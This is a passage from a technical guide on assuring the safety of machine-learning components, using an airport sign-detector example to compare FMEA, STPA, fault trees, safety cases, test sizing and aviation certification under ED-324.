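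The RPN can also put failures in the wrong order. A catastrophic failure with scores of 10, 2 and 3 gets only 60, so a team that worked strictly by RPN would deal with the missing images first. The occurrence score depends on what the analysts count. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) uses an occurrence scale that runs from "failure unlikely", below 0.01 per cent, to "failures inevitable", above 5 per cent. Pai's requirements let the network miss 10 per cent of images, at the top of this scale, but let the whole component miss only 0.02 per cent of signs, near the bottom.

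Schmitt and colleagues provide a useful checklist, although some of its remedies don't fit the failures they are meant to address. For instance, it pairs inadequate feature engineering (choosing and preparing the model's inputs) with keeping records of data transformations, which would help developers trace the problem but not fix it. Schmitt and colleagues leave a worked example to a later publication, so it is not yet clear whether the method finds problems that experienced developers would miss.

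### Weighting errors by how often they matter in use

FMEA scores are mostly judgements, but engineers can also measure a model's reliability. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose a method with four steps:

1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same right answer.
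2. Use data from operation to estimate how likely the next input is to fall in each cell.
3. Sample inputs from each cell and measure the share that the model gets wrong.
4. Weight each cell's error rate by the probability of that cell, and add up the results.

The formula is:

λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Here λ is the probability that the model misclassifies the next input, Opᵢ is the probability that this input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the error rate in that cell. The formula resembles the one for combining error rates across scenarios, but a computer generates the cells instead of people having to name them. Sampling within cells also tests small variations on known inputs, which an ordinary test set may not contain.

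Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on points in a square, which they divide into 62,500 cells. The model's average error rate across the cells was 0.30 per cent. Weighting the cells by how often inputs fell in them raised it to 0.49 per cent, because the model made most of its errors near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs were also common.

However, the model's error rate on the test set was 1.8 per cent, nearly four times the weighted estimate. If the test data represent use, both figures estimate the same thing. Part of the gap may arise because the method treats the model's majority answer as correct in any cell without labelled data, so a model that is wrong throughout such a cell gets a perfect score there. A sign detector that fails in low sun, for example, could be wrong throughout a cell of low-sun images. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption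 is strong where a model has whole regions of failure, and suggest paying people to label more examples.

The published upper confidence bound, 0.4899 per cent, also appears too low. The paper's formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, which gives about 0.9 per cent with the reported variance of 0.000004.

Images have too many possible cells to test them all, so the researchers compress the images and test a sample of cells. For an underwater inspection vehicle, they reduced each image from 196,608 numbers to 8. They found that adversarial training on deliberately altered images made the vehicle's object detector more reliable. The same training was less successful for a ground vehicle that reads traffic signs, where it reduced the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. The researchers warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness.

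The method assumes that successive inputs are independent, so for the sign detector it would estimate missed images, not missed signs. It also can't establish how low λ needs to be. For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues used a HAZOP to trace how a misclassified object could bring the vehicle too close to equipment such as a pipeline. They then used a fault tree to show how engineers could derive an acceptable error rate. Engineers can therefore use the bottom-up estimate to check whether the component meets a target set from the top down.

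### Correct outputs that lead to hazards

A learned component that never makes errors can still be unsafe in some systems. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) classifies a component's outputs by how they can lead to hazards. The categories depend on whether the output is accurate and whether developers expected such behaviour from the requirements and their tests.

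| | Accurate output | Output with error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | A lane-keeping system correctly locates old markings that no longer apply, and follows them out of its lane | Sensor errors make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is, and the car crosses it |
| Unexpected | A drone banks left to avoid a head-on collision, as it learned to do, but the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right | A car fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background |

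A system trained with rewards is "accurate" when it chooses the action with the highest reward. The drone's left turn is accurate only in this sense, so the category also covers mistakes in what developers chose to reward.

In the braking example, another output is accurate but dangerous. The detector correctly reports "no sign", which leads the controller to release the brakes too soon. An FMEA limited to the ways the detector could fail would omit this event.

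Smith and colleagues distinguish these hazard contribution modes from failure modes because many failures are harmless and some correct outputs can be harmful. They intend analysts to use hazard contribution modes alongside FMEA. The categories also suggest remedies. Developers can often prevent expected problems through better data and training, while handling unexpected ones depends more on monitors, fallbacks and diverse channels.

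The method combines the two directions of analysis because it needs a safety threshold for the component's output, which analysts derive from the system's hazards. However, Smith and colleagues leave interactions between components out of scope. Their categories would prompt an analyst to ask whether a correct "no sign" output could be dangerous, but the answer depends on how the controller uses that output.

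### Component fault and deficiency trees

Component fault trees let analysts include those connections. They draw a small fault tree for each component, showing how internal faults and bad inputs can produce bad outputs. They then connect the outputs of one component to the inputs of the next to form a tree for the whole system.

Zeller, in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, describes component fault and deficiency trees, an extension that Siemens used for systems with learned parts. Besides faults, these trees include deficiencies, each of which combines a weakness with the condition that triggers it. For the sign detector, the weakness might be poor recognition in glare, and the trigger might be low sun. In the car industry, *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) likewise attributes hazardous behaviour to insufficiencies in specification or performance that particular conditions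 activate.

The Siemens case study concerned PANORover, a small vehicle that brakes automatically to avoid collisions. It measures distance with ultrasonic sensors, detects pedestrians with a camera and a neural network, and combines the results. The analysts considered two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop, and built a tree for each component from the sensors to the actuators. They then looked for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults and deficiencies that can cause a hazard.

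In the braking system, for example, the minimal cut sets for a missing alert would include:

- the camera fails;
- the controller fails;
- the network misses the sign in low sun.

Each of these failures is enough by itself to cause a missing alert. If the designers added an airport map that could raise alerts independently, the third failure would cause a missing alert only if the map also failed, for example by omitting the restricted area. The same would be true of a camera failure, but a controller failure would still block every alert. A cut set with one member therefore shows where the design lacks a second layer of protection.

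Zeller reports that different experts can build the component trees separately and reuse them in later projects. The case study showed that the method was feasible, but there is still no agreed way to assign probabilities to deficiencies.

Zeller also suggests that analysts should sometimes show a weakness and its trigger as separate events. This would be important for a system with two cameras, because low sun could blind both at once. If each camera's tree included low sun only as part of that camera's deficiency, the two deficiencies would look independent.

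### The case for starting with the parts

Suppliers often have to build a component before they know the whole system. The car industry calls this an "element out of context". As *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains, the supplier documents its assumptions about how the customer will use the part, and uses them to derive the likely weaknesses and how often they may occur. It then passes on what it has learned about those weaknesses and their triggers.

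The supplier of the sign detector might assume a certain camera height, a top taxi speed of 30 knots, and pilots who are also looking for signs. A customer who kept to these assumptions could reuse much of the supplier's evidence. A customer who wanted automatic braking without pilots could reuse the measurements of missed signs, but would have to reassess how many misses are acceptable. For some components, such as general-purpose models with benchmark scores, evidence exists long before anyone chooses a use for them.

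Examining a model can also reveal faults that no list of system functions would suggest. The aircraft detector that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter had one such fault. A sign detector might learn to recognise the grass verge behind the signs in its training images instead of the signs themselves. It could then pass every test at airports with grass verges but miss signs on a concrete apron. Engineers could test for this by covering the sign in each image and checking whether the detector still reports one.

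The data pipeline can contain equally unexpected faults. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to an image generator for artists. The FMEA of its data processing covered six filtering steps and found 22 failure modes, 12 of them with clear social or ethical consequences. In one, a filter meant to remove non-English text also removes new English words used by particular social groups, so the generator may serve artists from those groups badly. STPA found the same problem, which suggests that examining the data pipeline mattered more than the choice of method.

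### The case against starting there

A supplier who doesn't know the context may spend a lot of effort on harmless errors. The braking system only has to recognise signs within 85 metres. If the network's developers measured average accuracy over all distances, they might spend months reducing misses at 200 metres, which would make no difference to safety.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) reports a related argument from advocates of STPA, that a bottom-up analysis begins with every possible failure, so the list can become very long, especially if it includes combinations. In a top-down analysis, they argue, analysts can stop looking for deeper causes once they have found an effective safeguard. Sulaman and colleagues reply that analysts can manage a long list by organising it into a hierarchy.

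Hazards that arise from interactions are harder to find with component-first methods. Before the Tempe crash, an FMEA of the classifier could have listed "the class changes between images". But the analysts could have recognised the effect only if they knew that the tracking software discarded an object's history at each change. Analysts using FMEA also normally consider one cause at a time, but in Tempe the braking delay and the inattentive operator made the classifier's mistakes more dangerous.

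### FMEA and STPA on the same systems

These arguments suggest that STPA should find more hazards than FMEA, particularly those involving software and interactions. Sulaman and colleagues tested this on a system that warns a driver of a possible collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher had analysed the system with STPA for an earlier paper, *Hazard analysis of collision avoidance system using STPA*. A second researcher applied FMEA, using the same documents but without seeing the STPA results.

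STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21 failure modes. The paper counts 13 as shared, 9 as unique to STPA and 8 as unique to FMEA, but its detailed comparison matches the 13 shared failure modes to only 11 STPA hazards, because two of those hazards each correspond to two failure modes. STPA therefore found 11 hazards that FMEA missed.

In three of those 11, a false signal or a malfunction makes the car brake unnecessarily. STPA requires the analyst to consider when giving a command would be dangerous, which may be why it found them. STPA missed a failure of the switch from automatic to manual braking, which had the highest RPN in the FMEA. It also missed an attacker who imitates a sensor. At least for this system and this analyst, this contradicts Leveson and Thomas's report that STPA found everything the older methods did.

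Sulaman and colleagues found no clear difference in the types of hazard that the two methods identified, although STPA gave more detail about the causes. Neither method identified any hazards from human error, perhaps because the system involves little human input. The researchers did not time the work precisely, but estimated that the two analyses took about the same time. Only one analyst used each method, so the differences may reflect the analysts as much as the methods.

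The FMEA detection scale is also confusing. The paper defines a score of 5 as a very high chance of finding the problem, but assigns high scores to problems that are hard to find. Under the written definition, the braking switch's RPN would have been 40 instead of 80.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used FMEA, STPA and fault trees, applying a different technique to each of three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

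| Technique | Share of all software safety requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about 36 per cent more requirements than FMEA in 23 per cent more time. It may have needed even longer, because each session was limited to two hours. The first column, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call recall, measures each technique's share of the total output, since the three figures add up to 100 per cent. It does not measure how much of a complete list each technique found, so a technique that produced many trivial requirements would score well.

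Neither comparison focused on a learned component, so Rismani and colleagues' study of the image generator is especially relevant. One researcher led all the analyses and spent 10 to 12 hours applying each method to each part of the project.

| Part of the project | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 failure modes | 22 unsafe control actions |
| Combining the generator with content filters | 14 failure modes | 16 unsafe control actions |

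The counts are not directly comparable, because failure modes and unsafe control actions are different things, and Rismani and colleagues did not try to make either list complete. In the data work, both methods identified filters that removed too much or too little. Only STPA identified the risk that the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements might deliver them too late for the developers to use. The researchers included the teams in the STPA control structure, whereas their FMEA covered only the filtering steps. An FMEA of how the teams communicate might have identified the delay too.

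Together, the three studies support using both methods where the budget allows. STPA is better for finding dangerous commands and poor communication, and FMEA is better for checking that nobody has overlooked a part or a step. There is too little evidence to say how much either method would add for a learned component in a vehicle or an aircraft.

### When the component misses its target

Component-first work can also show that a requirement is impractical to meet. Suppose the sign detector misses 1 sign in 1,000 in low-sun tests, while the requirement allows 1 in 10,000. If each doubling of the training data reduced missed signs by a fifth, as it did for missed images in the earlier learning-curve example, achieving the tenfold reduction by retraining the network would take more than ten doublings, or over a thousand times as much data.

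The engineers should then reconsider the architecture. If they added an airport map that could raise alerts independently, it would need to catch nine in ten of the signs that the detector misses in low sun. Dong and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which engineers retrain the model, change other components, and recalculate the fault tree until the risk to the whole system is tolerable. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), about an emergency brake for cars, describes a process in which developers must modify the function and update its requirements if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

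The analysts also have to reassess the hazards after each change. An out-of-date map could raise false alerts, so in the FHA they have to consider how often the crew would get them and whether they would start to ignore the system. If the designers instead switched off the detector in low sun, they would replace missed signs with a frequent but announced loss of function, and the analysts would have to decide whether the pilots could cope with it. Relaxing the limit to 1 in 1,000 would be reasonable only if one of these analyses showed that the system could tolerate more misses, not just because the network couldn't do better.

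## Verifying the system and arguing that it is safe

After the designers have identified the hazards, chosen an architecture, set targets and analyzed the components, a reviewer who did none of this work has to judge whether the system is safe enough to use. The reviewer asks whether the engineers built the system correctly (verification) and whether they built the right system (validation). A sign detector could meet every requirement and still fail validation if the airline's airports mark restricted areas with painted lines instead of signs.

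### The chain from hazard to evidence

Engineers usually present their work to the reviewer as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument links each hazard to a constraint on the system, then to requirements on the components, and finally to evidence that the components meet them. The table gives a short example for the missed sign, with an invented test result.

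| Step | Content | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An aircraft taxis towards a restricted area and the crew has not noticed | Pilots seldom miss a sign, which keeps the severity at MINOR |
| Constraint | The system must warn the crew while the aircraft can still stop | The crew reacts within 3 seconds |
| Component requirement | The learned component must report a No Entry sign from at least 66 metres away, and miss fewer than 1 in 5,000 | The aircraft taxis at 30 knots or less and meets two such signs per flight |
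| Evidence | The component missed none of 15,000 independent test approaches | The test approaches resemble those in service |

A reviewer should follow the chain in both directions. Going down, they check that every hazard leads to a constraint, every constraint to requirements that are enough to satisfy it, and every requirement to evidence. Going up, they ask which requirement each test result supports. Common breaks include:

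- a hazard that the requirements don't cover, such as a restricted area whose sign has blown down;
- a requirement too weak for its constraint, such as a recall of 0.9 with no limit on how the misses cluster;
- evidence from the wrong conditions, such as images taken 10 to 16 metres from a sign;
- evidence about an earlier version of the network;
- a result that supports no requirement, such as a high score on a public benchmark.

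The step from system to component is especially easy to get wrong when the component is learned. *The Missing Link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2022) proposes a template for this part of the argument for perception components. The template is deductive, so the system-level claim has to follow from the component's requirements. Pai's recall target would not support such an argument, because a network can meet the target and still violate the safety objective.

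Some requirements have no number to test against. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) suggests that manufacturers give a complete table of tests for each specific requirement, such as a minimum following distance. For a general requirement, they should describe how the system responds in the relevant scenarios and support their argument with quantified evidence. "The alert must not distract the crew unnecessarily" would be a general requirement for the braking system. The evidence might include the rate of false alerts and the results of trials with pilots.

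### SACE and UL 4600

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides ready-made argument structures for whole systems. SACE comes from the University of York, as does AMLAS, which covers the learned components inside those systems. The top claim in a SACE argument is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Engineers divide this into a claim about operation in the conditions the system was designed for and a claim about what happens outside them.

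The engineers identify hazardous scenarios within the intended conditions and write a "safe operating concept", which specifies how the system must behave to keep those scenarios from causing harm. Then, at each level of the design, they must support every safety requirement with evidence, more detailed requirements at the next level down, or both. They must also show that they have dealt with any new dangers the design introduces. For example, an airport map may satisfy a requirement to detect areas without signs, but the engineers then have to deal with out-of-date maps.

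SACE also requires a separate argument wherever the safety case depends on a judgement. For example, engineers must list the hazards, show that each is under control, and explain why they believe the list is sufficiently complete. However, SACE relies on an existing definition of "sufficiently safe", and it covers only work done before the system enters service.

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is a standard from the American organisation UL that lists topics a safety case must address. It describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and UL expects design teams to add items of their own. The standard sets neither pass/fail criteria for safety nor an acceptable level of risk. A company can therefore conform by addressing the topics properly, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

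SACE and UL 4600 are compatible, since SACE helps engineers structure an argument and UL 4600 helps them notice what they have left out. Neither fits the braking system exactly. UL 4600 is for vehicles that operate without human supervision, whereas the braking system warns pilots who remain in charge. The system's designers could still use the same chain of reasoning.

### Testing the model, the component and the system

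Testers can run the network alone, the learned component with all its processing, or the whole system. Each level of testing provides evidence for different claims.

| Level | What the testers run | What they can learn | What they can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The network, on labelled images | How often it is wrong, in which conditions, and whether it relies on irrelevant features | Whether the component raises the alert in time |
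| Component | Preprocessing, network and confirmation step, on filmed approaches | How many signs it misses and how far away it reports the others | Whether the alert reaches the crew and they stop |
| System | The aircraft or a simulator, with the controller, warning system and crew | Whether the parts work together and prevent the hazard | The rate of very rare misses, unless there are thousands of runs |

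Model tests are cheap and help developers find the cause of a problem. The National Academies suggest changing the background of test images to see whether the model's output changes, because one system for telling bears from dogs used snow as evidence of a bear. The same test would show whether the sign detector relies on grass verges.

The requirement of 1 missed sign in 5,000 applies to the component, so only component tests can support it directly. These tests need reliable data on where the signs are. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) treats this reference data as one of three main parts of a perception test, along with the scenarios and the criteria for passing. If people label the signs from the same camera images that the network receives, they may overlook signs hidden by glare. Those signs would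 then be left out of the test, and the miss rate would seem lower than it is. Using surveyed sign positions as the reference would avoid this.

Some failures appear only when the whole system runs. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes simulations of Apollo, an open-source driving system, changing lanes in traffic. At a low speed, Apollo failed in a wide range of situations, mainly because it could not find a feasible manoeuvre while the car was moving. At twice that speed, it drove more aggressively and failed less often, but some runs ended in accidents when it switched from waiting to changing lanes. Testing an object detector alone would not have revealed these problems.

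The National Academies recommend that a separate team do the verification and collect its own data. Otherwise, the same oversight can affect both the training and test data. For example, if the people who forgot to film signs in low sun for training also design the test, the network may pass without being tested in low sun, the condition it handles worst.

### How many encounters make a test?

Suppose the component's true miss rate is p and the test consists of n independent encounters with signs. The probability that it misses none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁴, a component exactly at this limit should have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck:

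(1 − 0.0002)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9998 ≈ 15,000

If the testers allow one miss, they must add the probability of exactly one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

This requires about 23,700 encounters. The longer test gives a good component a better chance of passing, as the table shows.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 50,000 |
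|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 39% | 97% |

A component twice as good as it needs to be would fail the shortest test more than three times in four. Developers who plan for that test therefore need a component far better than the limit requires, or they risk rejecting one that is good enough.

The testers must choose the number of allowed misses before they start. If they run 15,000 encounters, see one miss and then extend the test to 23,700, they give the component two chances to pass. A component whose miss rate is exactly at the limit would then pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

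Images from the same encounter do not count separately, because they show the same sign in nearly the same conditions. At twelve images per encounter, 15,000 images come from only 1,250 encounters. If the component missed no signs in those encounters, the testers could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that it misses fewer than about 1 in 420, which is twelve times the permitted rate. Repeatedly filming the same sign on the same afternoon has a similar drawback, so the testers should spread the encounters over many signs, airports and days.

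At two signs per flight, 15,000 encounters would take 7,500 flights. Ten aircraft each making four flights a day would need about six months, and the result would apply only to the mix of conditions they met. Much stricter targets become impractical, since a limit of 10⁻⁷ misses per encounter would require about 30 million encounters without a miss.

### What simulation adds and assumes

In a simulator, testers can start before the aircraft is ready, create rare or dangerous situations, and run many more cases than they could film. They can also use real components, for example by feeding simulated images to the onboard computer. Hawkins and colleagues warn that every simulation is a model of the world, and that it can be difficult to show the model is close enough. If the simulator draws glare as a uniform white haze but a real lens produces streaks, even a million simulated approaches may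 be poor evidence of how the system performs in low sun.

Testers can check this by filming real approaches, recreating them in the simulator, and comparing the network's outputs. If the network misses a quarter of the real images in low sun but only a tenth of the simulated ones, the simulator is too easy. Close agreement is reassuring only for the conditions they compared.

Rare failures pose a different problem, because a simulator that reproduces normal traffic will spend most of its time on easy cases. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, recommends simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. If P(s) is the probability of situation s in normal operation, and Q(s) is its probability in the simulator, the estimated probability of harm from n simulated cases is:

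(1/n) · Σ h(s) · P(s) / Q(s)

Here h(s) is 1 if the case ends in harm and 0 if it does not.

Suppose low sun accounts for 5 per cent of real encounters and half of the simulated ones. In 10,000 simulated encounters, the component misses ten signs, all in low sun. Each miss has a weight of 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1, so the estimated miss rate is 10 × 0.1 / 10,000, or 10⁻⁴, which is half the limit. If low sun instead accounts for 30 per cent of real encounters, the same ten misses give a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴, three times the limit. The method saves a great deal of testing, but engineers need to know how common each situation is.

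In an example from Dietterich, researchers searched for failures of a system that detects runways. Their method chose situations that were likely in operation or close to known failures, and 57.2 per cent of its samples were failures, compared with 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen ones. After correction, the researchers estimated a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, which agrees well with the random sample. This useful check was possible only because failures were fairly common. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, a random sample large enough for the comparison would be infeasible to collect.

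Engineers can also prove some properties mathematically instead of testing them. For example, they could prove that a braking controller never releases the brakes merely because the sign has left the camera's view. Such a proof covers every state in the model of the controller, so it doesn't depend on engineers testing enough cases. But it applies to the real controller only if the model matches it, and the National Academies say that current proof methods do not scale to large neural networks. For the braking system, proof is therefore more useful for the controller and the confirmation step than for the network.

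### Assessing Apollo for a Dutch highway

One assessment of Apollo shows how much a reviewer can learn by examining a design before testing it. *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) gives the detailed results for version 7.0 of Apollo's perception system on a 3.4-kilometre stretch of the A270 highway in the Netherlands.

The researchers first described the operating domain. They then analysed the hazards, graded the risks and set safety goals for the vehicle. They used fault trees to turn the vehicle's goals into goals for individual components, and derived 58 safety requirements from these, some for conventional software and some specific to machine learning. For each requirement, they searched Apollo's documents and code for design choices that would satisfy it, and recorded a verdict with reasons.

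They found 38 of the 58 requirements met at the design level, including all those for conventional software. The 20 unmet requirements were all specific to machine learning and made up most of that category. This fits the rest of the development process, where engineers have decades of established practice for ordinary software but much less for specifying data or handling a model's uncertainty.

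The share of requirements that Apollo met, 66 per cent, does not measure how safe it was, because the requirements differ in importance and one unmet requirement could be enough to cause a crash. Meeting a requirement at the design level shows only that the design includes a suitable measure, which may still work badly when the car is moving. The 20 unmet requirements are more informative, because each identifies a place where the designers would need to add a safeguard or justify its absence. Apollo's developers had not designed it specifically for this stretch of road, and later versions may have closed some of the gaps.

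### Assumptions that only operation can test

Some parts of a safety case remain uncertain however carefully engineers test. The National Academies find that learned components depend on assumptions "which cannot be checked prior to deployment", particularly when they must recognise new objects or detect that the system has left its operating domain. The engineers are assuming that their data vary in all the important ways that future unexpected cases will.

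Engineers should therefore list these assumptions in the safety case and give someone the job of monitoring each one. For the braking system, the list might include the following:

| Assumption | What the operator can measure | Reason to act |
|---|---|---|
| An aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight | Signs passed, from the aircraft's position and the airport map | At four signs per flight, the permitted miss rate falls to 1 in 10,000 |
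| Low sun affects 5 per cent of encounters | The sun's calculated position at each encounter | The share rises, for example after a change of timetable |
| Pilots still look for signs themselves | How often they begin to slow down before the alert | They increasingly wait for the alert |
| The novelty detector rejects unfamiliar signs | A regular sample of the images it accepted | People find an unfamiliar sign among them |

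Monitoring cannot replace testing before deployment, because rare failures take time to appear. If the miss rate rose to 1 in 1,000, five times the limit, an aircraft would on average encounter about 1,000 signs, over 500 flights, before its first miss. The operators of a large fleet would notice sooner if they shared their records.

Operators also need a way to report hazards that nobody listed. Dietterich treats the numbers of anomalies and near misses as key indicators, but they can be misleading. An airline that starts to encourage reports may record more near misses even if its aircraft are no more dangerous than before, and an airline that records very few may not be looking for them.

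When a report reveals a new hazard, the engineers add it to the list and follow the chain down again. Suppose an airport starts using portable No Entry signs that stand much lower than permanent ones. The engineers would first check whether the operating domain includes such signs. They might then collect images of the signs, add the closures to the map, or tell crews that the system does not cover these signs. Until they do one of these, the operator could stop relying on the system at that airport.

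Dietterich argues that design is never finished and that the team should keep its design process ready to resume. If the engineers did not write down why they chose 66 metres or two signs per flight, their successors will struggle to work out which parts of the design a new taxi speed or airport affects.

### What to redo after a change

How much work a change requires depends on where it enters the chain. Engineers have to recheck everything below that point, then confirm that nothing above it depended on the old design.

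| Change | What the engineers have to redo | What they can usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the network for the same task | Model and component tests, and some system tests | Hazards, system constraints and error-rate targets |
| Lower the confirmation threshold from six images to five | Component tests of missed signs and false alerts | Model tests |
| Add airports with different signs | Operating domain, data requirements and tests for the new conditions | Results for the old airports, if the network is unchanged |
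| Allow the system to brake by itself | Hazard analysis and everything below it | Measurements of how often the component misses signs |

A retrained network needs the full set of component tests even if the developers added only a few images, because training adjusts parameters that affect its answers to every image. The new version may detect low signs that the old one missed but miss faded signs that the old one detected. A better average would hide these new misses, so the testers should compare the two versions on the same encounters and examine every sign that only the old version detected.

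Developers also can't assume that retraining a system on its failures will remove them. Dietterich describes AdvSim, a method that alters the movements of other vehicles in a simulation to make a driving system fail. The altered traffic increased collisions by 376 per cent. After the researchers retrained the system on both the original and altered cases, it still collided in 17.7 per cent of cases. These cases were deliberately difficult, so the figure does not describe ordinary driving.

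Each time developers study the failures in a test set and retrain, they fit the network a little more closely to that set, so the set becomes worse evidence of how the network will perform in new encounters. Using new encounters for each test avoids this problem, but with enough attempts a version may still pass by luck. If a team submitted twenty versions in turn, each with a miss rate exactly at the limit, and tested each on 15,000 new encounters, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one passed. Reviewers should therefore ask how many earlier versions failed, and demand a longer test if there were many.

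### Confirmation bias

Leveson has criticised safety cases for inviting confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers whose task is to show that a system is safe may collect favourable results, explain away awkward ones and stop when the argument looks complete. In hazard analysis, they instead look for ways the system could cause harm.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers. The people who produced it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades.

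Defenders of safety cases reply that the bias comes from the people and the incentives, and would also affect a company that submitted only test reports. An explicit argument at least gives a critic something specific to challenge. In the missed-sign example, a sceptic can dispute the figure of two signs per flight or the choice of test approaches without having to reconstruct the designers' reasoning.

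This reply depends on a critic with the skill and independence to find the weak points. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, explains that the assessor may work for the same company as the developers and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team carry out the detailed technical assessment. Such an auditor would probably notice a requirement with no test result, but might not notice that all the low-sun images had the sun behind the camera.

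Companies can reduce the risk by having a separate team argue that the system is unsafe. For the sign detector, that team would look for conditions in which the network misses every image of a sign, and estimate how often aircraft encounter those conditions. It should also have the authority to run its own tests, because the developers probably haven't filmed the approaches that would prove them wrong.

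## Meeting aviation, automotive and industrial standards

Reviewers of aircraft, cars and factory machines usually work from published standards, many of which predate the use of neural networks in these systems. The newer standards for learned components combine the function-first and component-first approaches. Engineers first analyse the system's hazards, which determine what the component must do and how strictly they must develop it. They then examine the component's data, training and test results. The standards differ in how much harm they allow a learned component to cause and in the evidence they require.

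### Why the existing aviation rules don't fit

Developers of aircraft software follow DO-178C. They trace their code back to written requirements, and at the stricter levels they also measure code coverage to find branches that no test has run.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why these checks work poorly for a neural network. Nobody can trace an individual parameter to a requirement. Every neuron also helps process every input, so a single test image can bring coverage to 100 per cent. A sign detector could therefore have full coverage without ever being tested in low sun.

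### ED-324 and the machine learning constituent

SAE and the European standards body EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to address this problem. Its main standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A presentation on the seventh draft, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), shows that the committee wants to keep the existing standards and add a stage between them. The work would run as follows:

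1. Analysts carry out an FHA, as for any other system. If the result calls for level A or B, the developers can't use ED-324.
2. System engineers write requirements for the "machine learning constituent", the standard's term for a learned component.
3. Developers collect the data, train the model, and verify both against the requirements. The standard calls this part of the work learning assurance.
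4. Software and hardware engineers build the trained model into the aircraft's equipment, following DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, DO-254.
5. System engineers verify the complete system.

EASA and the committee draw this process as a W. In the committee's version, the first V covers designing and verifying the model, and the second covers implementing it in real equipment.

Engineers switch from function-first to component-first work at the constituent, so where they draw its boundary matters. Pai put the confirmation step inside the learned component, which made it possible to write a requirement about missed signs. If the step had stayed in the controller, the constituent's developers might have received only a miss rate per image, with no limit on how the misses cluster.

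*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* notes that EASA gives little guidance on this handover. Pai's reliance on misses being independent shows how easily the handover can go wrong.

The fourth step can introduce errors because developers train a network on powerful computers, but the aircraft runs it on a much smaller one, often with less precise arithmetic. Rounding could turn a weak detection of a distant sign into a miss. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that engineers must test the model again after integration, because they can't check for such errors by examining software and hardware items separately. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which describes a processor design for running networks, treats compliance with DO-178C and DO-254 as a key consideration for the compiler that translates a network for the processor.

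According to the presentation, a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. For a sign detector, "correct" can only mean that it meets its requirements, including its permitted miss rate.

The first issue of ED-324 covers only models that developers train on labelled examples and that stop learning before they enter service. It also leaves out information security and human factors. The omission of human factors would matter for the braking system, whose MINOR rating is based on the assumption that pilots keep looking for signs themselves. Its designers would have to support that assumption with evidence from outside ED-324.

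### Is ED-324 finished?

ED-324 was still a draft in early December 2026. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and lists a meeting on 7 December.

The new date may not match the actual publication date, since the same page gives 31 December 2020 for the group's first report, which the 2025 presentation dates to 30 April 2021. EUROCAE expects three companion documents in June 2027: supporting information, worked use cases, and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require. Early users may therefore have the objectives about six months before the worked use cases.

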